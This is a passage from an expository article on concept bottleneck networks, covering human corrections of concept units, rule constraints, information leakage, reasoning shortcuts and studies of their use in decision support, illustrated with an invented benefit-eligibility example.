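Because the answer depends only on the units, a person can overwrite one of them and recompute the answer, which is called an intervention. Suppose the benefit network takes scanned letters as input, and an applicant's marriage certificate is badly faded. The network gives "spouse" a value of 0.1 and the other five units 0.98 each. The product is $0.1 \times 0.98^5 = 0.09$, so the network rejects the application. If a clerk who can read the certificate sets "spouse" to 1, the product rises to 0.90 and the network approves the application.

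The clerk can also use interventions to explain a refusal. If switching on the "distance" unit alone would turn the refusal into an approval, the clerk can tell the applicant that distance was the reason. This explains the network's calculation, and it is only as good as the match between the units and the facts they are named after.

In the basic design, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Some later models also update related concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, fixes the corrected values and samples the remaining concepts from their probabilities given the input and the corrections. A clerk who corrected the patient's status would not have to correct every concept that depends on it.

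### When a criterion has no unit

Suppose the developer forgets distance and builds only five units. If each unit is strictly 0 or 1, two applicants who meet the other five criteria look identical after the bottleneck, so the network must give them the same answer even if one lives 20 miles from an in-patient and the other 80. If it approves them, it will be wrong about everyone who fails on distance alone.

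An ordinary test would again barely reveal the omission, but the network would score at most 92% on a near-miss test. The clerk cannot fix this by intervening, because there is no distance unit to correct. And if the units can take intermediate values and the developer trains both parts jointly, one of the other five units may end up encoding information about distance.

### The 2020 experiments

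Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels were unreliable, so the researchers gave every bird the attributes that most birds of its species had. The other task used 36,369 data points from knee X-rays. The network had to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, and its concepts were ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

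The table gives the error rate for birds and the root mean square error for X-rays. Lower is better for both. An ordinary network has no concept units, so the researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the concepts from its hidden layers.

| Network | Species | Bird attributes | Arthritis grade | X-ray concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
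| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on X-rays. It also needed less training data on X-rays, where a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the examples matched an ordinary network trained on all of them.

To simulate interventions, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results, as expected, because its second part had learned from true labels. A jointly trained network with $\lambda = 0.01$ became slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, which suggests that its units no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

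Interventions also improved accuracy on birds, but large gains required correcting several groups of attributes. These results are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

Another experiment tested whether the networks used the background as a shortcut. The researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck networks. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poor guide to whether a bird had it.

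This protection depends on each unit detecting the concept it is named for. In the invented benefit office, a "spouse" unit could learn to detect blue forms and still match all its concept labels. The bottleneck would prevent the network from using colour for anything else, but the sister with the blue form would still be approved.

Bottlenecks have become more accurate since these 2020 results. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy on the birds, compared with 80.1% for the 2020 joint network. On a 100-class set of photographs, its best bottleneck scored 96.1%, and a simple classifier using the same image features without a bottleneck scored 96.6%. The gap remained large on a 365-class set of scenes, where, with an older image network, the bottleneck scored 35.4% and the simple classifier 47.3%.

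### Placing a rule on the concepts

Concept units can contradict each other. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) notes that concept predictions rarely satisfy every rule in a set of logical rules, even when nobody has tampered with the input. A user who knows how concepts relate to each other and to the answer can build that knowledge into the network.

In *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, Konstantinov and Utkin (2024) treat the answer as one more concept and limit which combinations of concept values can occur. Their example has two species of woodpecker, two head colours and three bill shapes, which makes 12 combinations. An expert supplies the rule "if the head is red and the bill is dagger-shaped or all-purpose, the bird is a red-headed woodpecker". This excludes the two combinations in which a European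 green woodpecker has a red head and either of those bills, leaving ten.

The simplest version of their method adds a final layer that works as follows:

1. Predict a probability for each of the 12 combinations.
2. Set the two forbidden ones to zero.
3. Divide the rest by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Add up the combinations that contain a given value, such as "red head", to get its probability.

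Suppose, as an invented example, that the network starts with these probabilities:

| Species | Head | Bill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | Dagger | 0.20 | 0 |
| Green | Red | All-purpose | 0.10 | 0 |
| Green | Green | Chisel | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Red-headed | Red | Dagger | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Red-headed | Red | All-purpose | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Before the rule's correction, the green woodpecker is slightly more likely, at 0.51. Afterwards, the red-headed woodpecker is more likely, at 0.70. The rule is applied to every input because the layer is part of the network.

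The guarantee applies to the probabilities of whole combinations, so a user who picks the most likely value of each concept separately can still end up with a forbidden combination. Suppose the allowed combinations have these probabilities: 0.4 for a red-headed woodpecker with a red head and dagger bill, 0.3 for a green woodpecker with a red head and chisel bill, 0.2 for a green woodpecker with a green head and dagger bill, and 0.1 for a green woodpecker with a green head and all-purpose bill. The most likely individual values are "green woodpecker", "red head" and "dagger bill", which the rule forbids together. Picking the most likely allowed combination avoids this.

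A more efficient version predicts only the allowed combinations. For the benefit rule, six criteria and the answer make 128 combinations, of which 64 are allowed, because each pattern of criteria has exactly one right answer. But the 112 bird attributes would make about $5 \times 10^{33}$, far too many to list. For such cases Konstantinov and Utkin translate the rule into inequalities between probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability that criterion $i$ holds and $e$ is the probability of eligibility, the benefit rule becomes

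$$e \le p_i \ \text{ for each } i, \qquad e \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{6} (1 - p_i)$$

If all six criteria have a probability of 0.95, $e$ must lie between 0.70 and 0.95. A final layer can then output only values that satisfy these seven inequalities.

Konstantinov and Utkin present the inequalities as equivalent to the rule, which is true here but not in general. For example, if no two of three yes-or-no concepts can hold together, their method would require each pair of probabilities to sum to at most 1. Three probabilities of 0.5 meet this requirement, but they sum to 1.5, and under the rule all three can sum to at most 1. The versions that list combinations do not have this flaw.

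Rules can also replace missing labels. In a test with points on a square, a network learned the concepts from labels but received no labels for the answer, which it recovered from the rule. In another test, 5,000 images showed handwritten digits in white or blue, and the answer depended on the colour and whether the digit was odd. The network with the rule did better than networks without it when few images had labels, but the difference almost disappeared when half the labels were available.

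This design, unlike a strict bottleneck, computes the concepts and the answer together from earlier layers. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead builds relations such as mutual exclusion into the connections between concepts and answers.

### Concept whitening: giving each concept its own axis

A bottleneck layer passes all information through the chosen concepts, which is too strict when users only want to know where in a network a concept is represented. In an ordinary network, information about one concept is usually spread over many units, and different concepts overlap. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) reorganises a layer so that each chosen concept has its own axis and the remaining axes are left unassigned.

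The layer's features form a list of numbers $z$, with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how the features vary together. The method applies two operations:

$$z' = Q^{T} W (z - \mu), \qquad W^{T} W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

The first, whitening, uses $W$ to make the features uncorrelated and equally variable. Rotating whitened features keeps them uncorrelated, so the program can use the rotation $Q$ that makes examples of each concept score as high as possible on that concept's axis. Training alternates between the main task and the rotation, which it updates once every 20 batches. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main one doesn't need concept labels.

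Chen and colleagues added the module to four networks that recognise scenes, using everyday objects as concepts. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In an ordinary network, the average similarity between features of different concepts was 0.74, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Whitening reduced this similarity to 0.05. Adding a loss for recognising the concepts, without whitening, left it at about 0.74.

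In early layers, the axis for "airplane" responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and only later layers responded to aircraft themselves. An axis can therefore track something simpler than its name suggests. Whitening also causes problems for concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". If older applicants tend to have more capital, the axes for age and capital cannot match those criteria exactly and still be uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping related concepts and separating only the groups.

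### Concept labels without human labellers

Labelling every concept in every example is expensive, and many recent bottlenecks leave the work to other models. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use four steps:

1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, and remove suggestions that are too long, too similar to each other or to a class name, or absent from the images.
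2. Use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to score how well each concept matches each image.
3. Train a layer on top of an existing image network to reproduce these scores, and drop concepts that it cannot reproduce well.
4. Train a final layer that uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class.

This made bottlenecks possible for much larger tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a bottleneck with 4,505 concepts reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Building a bottleneck took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics chip.

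Besides similarity scores, labels can come from an object detector that searches the image for the concept or a vision-language model that answers a yes-or-no question about it, as *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. None of the three methods is fully reliable. In a test reported in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model that labeled bird photographs one at a time matched the human labels 74% of the time, though the human labels contain many errors.

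*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much quality is lost. It also introduces a hybrid in which experts label the concepts in 340 images. The hybrid estimates each concept in a new image from labelled images that a pretrained vision model represents similarly. The table gives F1 scores for a bottleneck with full human labels, the label-free method and the CLIP version of the hybrid.

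| Data | Concepts: human | Concepts: label-free | Concepts: hybrid | Answers: human | Answers: label-free | Answers: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

On faces, the label-free network gave the best answers but had the worst concepts, so good answers are not evidence that the concepts are right. The hybrid is more promising for enforcing a rule, because a few hundred expert labels recovered most of the lost concept quality, and the experts could label exactly the criteria in the rule.

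Methods that choose their own concepts are less useful for this purpose. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, starts from a pool of automatically discovered features and adds one at a time, each chosen to fix the bottleneck's current mistakes. The resulting bottleneck is small and accurate, but it may not include the concept "has paid four contributions".

### Residual channels for incomplete lists

A residual channel is a set of extra units, with no assigned meaning, that carry information from the input to the final step alongside the concepts. It addresses the forgotten distance criterion, because the network can learn to use distance even though it isn't one of the named concepts. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that the extra units may also carry information about the named concepts. Correcting "spouse" by hand may then not change the answer if another unit still indicates that the applicant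 is unmarried.

Later work supports the warning. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that networks whose answers depended more on the concept units were helped more by right corrections to those units and harmed more by wrong ones. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose adding a penalty for relying on the extra channel.

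In October 2026, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to make the extra units respond to corrections. For each input, their network predicts an average score for every concept and residual unit, and also how these scores vary together. When someone corrects a concept, the program updates the residual units to match. For one concept and one residual unit, the update is

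$$\mu_r' = \mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}\,(z_c - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the predicted averages, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the concept's score, $\sigma_{rc}$ is its covariance with the residual score, and $z_c$ is the corrected score. Suppose $\mu_c$ is $-1$, $\mu_r$ is 0.2, the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5. If a clerk's correction sets the concept's score to 2, the residual average rises by 1.5 to 1.7. In terms of probability, that unit goes from about 0.55 to 0.85.

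Training also includes an extra loss that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been replaced with their true values and the residual units have been updated. This rewards the network for using corrected concepts.

The researchers simulated incomplete concept lists by keeping only 22 of the 112 bird attributes and 9 of the 85 concepts for a set of animal photographs. The strict bottleneck in the table rounds each concept to 0 or 1. The concept embedding model, an earlier remedy, represents each concept by a list of numbers, which can also hold other information.

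| Network | Birds, all concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, all concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The residual units made little difference with complete feature lists, but with incomplete lists they recovered the accuracy that the strict bottleneck lost. On the bird task with 22 attributes, correcting all 22 raised the residual model's accuracy above 90%.

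The extra loss mattered most when the channel was large. With 20 residual units, the network responded to corrections even without the extra loss. With 500 units, correcting concepts hardly changed the network's accuracy without the extra loss. Adding the loss made it respond about as well as the 20-unit version. The update also works only if the network learns a substantial covariance between concepts and residual units, which training does not ensure.

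A residual channel can also lead the network to break a rule such as the benefit's. If the final step can weigh the extra units freely against the concepts, the network can approve an applicant whose "capital" unit is off. A developer could prevent this by multiplying the five known criteria by a single residual value between 0 and 1. The network could then refuse an applicant for a reason missing from the list, such as distance, but could never approve one who failed a named criterion.

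## Do networks with a bottleneck use the chosen features as intended?

A network with a strict bottleneck computes its answer only from its concept units, but this design does not ensure that each unit represents only its intended concept. A unit can carry extra information, which is called leakage, or represent a different concept altogether. Either fault can make the stated reasons wrong even when the answers are correct, and can cause a person's corrections to make the answers worse.

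### How one unit can carry two facts

Suppose the benefit network's "spouse" unit outputs 0.97 for married applicants whose capital is within the limit and 0.93 for married applicants who have too much. A clerk would read both values as a confident yes, and a test of the unit would count both as correct. But the final step receives the exact numbers, so it can learn to approve at 0.97 and refuse at 0.93. If the clerk correctly confirms that an applicant with too much capital is married, by changing 0.93 to 1, the network may approve the application because the change erased the information about capital.

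Joint training encourages this arrangement because, as explained earlier, better answers can outweigh a small rise in the concept loss.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single unit. They used the knee X-rays and ten concepts from the original bottleneck experiments and trained a separate network for each concept. For comparison, they gave a simple predictor the true value of the same concept. If the unit carried only its concept, predictions made from it should be about as accurate as those made from the true value.

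Jointly trained networks with a single unit had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 in grading arthritis, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true concepts. A jointly trained network with all ten units had an error of 0.42, so a single leaky unit did almost as well as ten. Independently trained networks had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those of the true concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence a unit. In the bird networks, even with independent training, the units for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour did not mark the leg. The maps are weaker evidence than the errors because the researchers suspect that existing saliency methods do not suit bottlenecks.

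### Leakage without any reward for it

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can persist even if the first part of the network never trains on the task. They trained two units to detect whether a handwritten digit is a 4 or a 5, using only images of other digits, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. They then fixed these units and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the units' outputs. The true concept labels would give 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%.

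This happens because a unit's output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 that looks somewhat like a 4 may get a slightly higher value than a 0, although both values mean "not 4". The outputs therefore preserve part of the layout of the data, which the second network can use.

Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, three independent numbers determined the answer, which was yes if at least two of them were positive. The researchers gave a jointly trained network a bottleneck of only two units, one for the sign of each of the first two numbers. Someone who knew only those two signs would rank a random yes above a random no 87.5% of the time. The network did so 99.9% of the time, because its two units also carried information about the third number.

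Adding a free unit for the missing concept did not solve this. The unit did not reliably represent the third number and sometimes carried information about the first two. Concept whitening, which gives each concept an uncorrelated axis, also failed to stop leakage in a test on digits, because two uncorrelated features can still contain information about each other.

### Rounding the units

One remedy for leakage is to round every unit to 0 or 1, so that 0.93 and 0.97 both become 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) states that a network with rounded units and independent training cannot, by definition, leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts were deliberately useless for the task. Networks with unrounded units still scored well, but rounding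 reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are useless.

Rounding limits how much information one unit can carry, but many units can still carry a lot together. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features captured more information about the digit images than one would expect.

Rounding can also reduce accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report that jointly trained networks identified 70.8% of birds when their units were unrounded and 65.0% when they were rounded, although both versions recognised 95.6% of the individual concepts correctly. On a set of animal photographs, the figures were 87.6% and 85.3%. Some of the lost accuracy presumably came from leakage, but rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. If a faded certificate gives "spouse" a value of 0.55 and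 a clear one gives it 0.99, both round to 1 and the final step can't distinguish them.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two kinds of leakage using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the unit's output and $Y$ the correct answer to the task. Concept-task leakage occurs if

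$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

so the unit reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does. Inter-concept leakage occurs if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

so the unit reveals more about some other concept than its own concept does.

In the benefit example, suppose the applicants who meet the other four criteria are equally divided among four groups: spouses and non-spouses of the patient, each with capital within or above the limit. Knowing whether an applicant is the patient's spouse then gives 0.31 bits of information about eligibility and none about capital. A unit that outputs 0.97 or 0.93 for spouses, as above, and 0.05 for everyone else gives 0.81 bits about eligibility and 0.5 bits about capital. Each figure is 0.5 bits more than the spouse feature itself gives, so both kinds of leakage are 0.5 bits.

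Besides weak concept training and incomplete lists, Parisini and colleagues identify two other causes: units that can hold too much information, and a final step of the wrong form. For instance, a weighted sum as the final step cannot express the benefit's distance criterion, so joint training can reduce error by encoding the missing combination in the units' exact values.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, applied both measures to four designs. In their benchmark, first released in June 2026, a network sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types. A known formula assigns the types, so the researchers know every concept's true value and its effect. The table gives leakage scores for one training run of each design, where zero means no leakage.

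| Design | How it represents concepts | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | One value per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | A list of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | A probability distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | Trained together with the answer | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design looks almost free of leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues warn that this is because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Its concepts can be free of leakage because they do not affect the answer until someone makes a correction. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model computes its answer from the concept units.

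The benchmark also tests more directly whether a network relies on leaked information, by replacing each concept output with the network's own answer, rounded to yes or no. This changes no answers, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing the additional information or from the replacement itself. In a label-free bottleneck, whose concept labels came from an image-and-caption model, the replacement lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3 percentage points. Supplying the true values lowered it by 14.7 points. A plain bottleneck trained on the formula's own concepts lost no accuracy when given its own rounded answers and gained 25.4 points when given the true values.

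Results on photographs were similar. On 25 species of birds, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a network trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered the label-free network's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. The label-free network's high accuracy before correction did not reliably indicate whether it used the named concepts.

### The case for harmless leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists are usually incomplete in practice, and a network without leakage, which uses only the listed concepts, can then neither be accurate nor fully explain the task.

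Leakage is "benign", on this view, if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency. If $R$ is the leaked part of the representation and $X$ is the input, then

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

which means that the leaked part holds all the useful information that the listed concepts lack. The other condition, localisation, requires the useful information about each listed concept to be in the part that a correction overwrites. Otherwise a correction may have no effect, as with the residual channels described earlier.

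Espinosa Zarlenga adds that these conditions describe only the representation, so the final step must also learn to use it properly. The proposed training method adds a loss that penalises wrong answers given after every concept has been corrected, the same kind used for the residual networks in the previous section.

In the main experiment, the network used 22 of the 112 bird attributes and 500 unrestricted units. With the additional loss, it identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted the 22 attributes almost as well as that bottleneck did. Correcting the predicted attributes further improved its bird identification.

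To check whether the two networks used concepts similarly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the networks shared 4.3 of these five, about as many as two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the additional loss, they shared 2.0.

These results show that a leaky network can be accurate and correctable, but they don't show that it bases its answers only on the listed concepts. The 500 units still influence its answers, and nobody has assigned them meanings. Espinosa Zarlenga also doesn't address the risk that such units encode shortcuts or fail on new kinds of data, treating it as a problem of deep networks in general.

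The robot benchmark shows that danger. Its training data covered six of ten foot types, and the concept list named only those six. The concept embedding design encoded the foot shapes of the other four types well enough that a separate classifier could recover them with 99% accuracy. But the final step had learned to use foot shape only from the six familiar types and relied little on this information. Even after perfect corrections, none of the four designs was more accurate than an ordinary network.

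Leakage is also easier to defend when the list of concepts is incomplete, as in identifying birds from a short list of attributes. But the benefit's six criteria fully determine eligibility, so extra information can help only by compensating for a unit's mistakes, and it could lead the network to approve someone who fails a criterion.

### When correcting some concepts makes things worse

A clerk will seldom check every concept, and correcting only some of them can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even without leakage. Suppose an applicant is married and has too much capital, but the network gets both facts wrong. It correctly refuses the application, but only because it predicts that the applicant has no spouse. If the clerk corrects only "spouse", the network wrongly approves the application, because its prediction about capital is still wrong.

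Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, examine how often corrections do harm on average. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the network's average loss over all cases, so a worse prediction for one applicant is not enough by itself.

They prove that sufficiency and localisation do not rule out such harm. For any amount of harm, there is an example in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as desired, and correcting the concepts does more harm than that. The proof uses squared errors on numerical answers, which have no upper limit. If the answer were a probability of eligibility, the squared error could not exceed 1.

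Correcting a concept unit can fail because the final step can learn to compensate for the unit's mistakes. Suppose "spouse" is always wrong for people with foreign marriage certificates, and an unlabelled unit detects those certificates. The final step can learn to reverse "spouse" whenever the unlabelled unit is on. If a clerk then corrects "spouse", the unlabelled unit stays on and the final step reverses the correct value.

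Training with all concepts corrected reduces harm at the end of the process but puts no direct limit on what happens on the way there. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss. For each batch of training cases, the program picks a random set of concepts, sets them to their true values, and then corrects one more. The penalty is

$$\max(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}},\, 0)$$

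where the two terms are the task loss before and after the last correction. If the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty adjusts the final step and the unrestricted units but not the concept predictions, which could otherwise become less accurate to make corrections look better.

They tested this on the birds with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting each network's concepts in 512 random orders. With only the loss for full correction, correcting every concept helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the network at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding the monotonic loss cut this to 51.4% and reduced the average worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

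The percentages overstate the problem because they count even tiny rises. Harm was more common when the listed concepts left more of the task unexplained, which supports the view that incomplete lists are a main cause. However, the tests used random orders, while a real clerk would choose which facts to check.

The person or program making the corrections can also be wrong. In the robot benchmark, a simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections improved the plain bottleneck 42% as much as perfect corrections did, while the language model's improved it only 11% as much. The language model was no better than chance at spotting knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

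### Penalising excess information

In February 2026, Galliamov and colleagues proposed a remedy based on the information bottleneck, an older principle for compressing data while keeping what matters for a task. If $Z$ stands for the features just before the concept layer, training tries to maximise

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C)$$

where $C$ here means the predicted concepts. The first two terms reward concepts that reflect the network's features and help to predict the answer. The last term penalises information about the input, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The method needs no extra labels or units.

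On the bird data, the method lowered a published leakage score for a jointly trained bottleneck from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. When the researchers removed the most useful half of the concepts, the score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it. This proportionally smaller improvement makes sense because the second term still rewards any information that helps with the answer, including information about the missing concepts.

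To test interventions, the researchers corrected groups of concepts in random order and averaged the accuracy over all stages. The penalty raised this average from 54.4% to 65.6% on birds and from 84.8% to 91.5% on animals. With the penalty, accuracy increased steadily as they corrected more groups, while the unpenalised network became less accurate partway through. The advantage on birds disappeared when they replaced 64 concepts with random ones.

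The bird averages don't fit the other results, because accuracy that starts at 72.7% and rises with every correction cannot average 65.6%. The two sets of figures may come from different conditions, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the exact levels. It is also unclear why the method works. Galliamov and colleagues found that the plain bottleneck sometimes kept less information about the input than the penalised one, and trying different values of $\beta$ was inconclusive.

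### Learning the wrong concepts

A unit can be free of leakage and still represent the wrong concept. This is the reasoning shortcut from the driving example, in which pedestrians registered as red lights without affecting the car's decision to stop. The simplest case is the rule $c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$, which is true if exactly one of two concepts is true. If a network learns both concepts inverted, the rule gives the same answer, because

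$$(1-c_1) \text{ XOR } (1-c_2) = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$$

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) tested this with pairs of handwritten zeros and ones. The network received the XOR rule and the correct answer for each pair, but no labels for the digits. In 11 of 20 runs, it learned to classify every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 while still giving the correct answer for every pair.

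The benefit's distance criterion has the same structure. It holds if the applicant lives under 50 miles away and the patient is an in-patient, or if the applicant lives at least 50 miles away and the patient is an out-patient. A network that inverted both concepts would still apply the criterion perfectly. But if an in-patient's spouse lived 80 miles away and the network rejected the spouse's application, its explanation would be that the patient is an out-patient and the applicant lives too near.

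More generally, a shortcut is possible when some relabelling $\alpha$ of the concepts leaves the rule's output $\beta$ unchanged:

$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$$

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) gives this definition. It matters mainly when training supplies labels for the answer but not for the concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule. For example, if the parts of a rule share no concepts, it may be possible to swap the concepts within one part without affecting the rest.

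The structure of the network can remove some shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives an example in which the label is the XOR of three bits. A network that reads all three bits together can assign concepts in 65,536 ways that fit every label. If it must read each bit separately and in the same way, only the correct assignment remains. Three zeros have the label 0, and the XOR of three equal values is that value, so the network must read 0 as 0, and likewise 1 as 1. This does not work for two bits, because swapping 0 and 1 in both leaves their XOR unchanged.

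Requiring the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts helps less. It reduces the 65,536 assignments to 576, but the network still learned a wrong one in a test reported in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023).

A few concept labels address the cause more directly. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to establish which digit is which. Background knowledge can also do this, but *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found that it helps only if it resolves an ambiguity that the answer labels do not. For instance, knowing that every patient is either an in-patient or an out-patient would not show who belongs to which group.

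Without such information, a network can at best express uncertainty. For a pair of images showing 1 and 0, it should give equal probability to "1, 0" and "0, 1". A network that predicts each digit independently cannot do this. If it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each image, it also gives "0, 0" and "1, 1" a quarter each, and the probability of the right answer falls to 0.5. Training therefore pushes it to commit to one reading. Networks that predict the concepts jointly avoid this, as do groups of networks trained to disagree. These methods can show a user that a concept is ambiguous, but they cannot determine its meaning.

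The problem is harder if the network must also learn the final step. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which training recovers both the right concepts and the right final step. They found that existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even when combined with several remedies.

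### Do these networks help people decide?

One way to use a bottleneck is to let the network decide clear cases and ask a person about uncertain concepts in the rest. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated this with Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct, just as an applicant is eligible only if all six criteria hold. Each network had to be 99% accurate on the boards it decided alone. The plain bottleneck could decide 79.8% of boards, and an ordinary network only 2.6%. With blurred images, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, and the bottleneck could decide only 58.8% of boards.

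Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested people instead in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, first released in August 2026. They analysed data from 705 participants in two online experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people sorted photographs into two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest".

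Each person classified ten items, which the researchers chose so that the network was right about eight. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four levels of support. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Network's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

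People did better when they saw the concepts than when they had no support, but neither experiment found a significant overall advantage over seeing the network's answer alone. The concepts did help people resist some of the network's mistakes. When the network misclassified an email, people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

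People mostly used the controls as intended. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, where the concepts were more open to interpretation, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and their changes did not improve accuracy.

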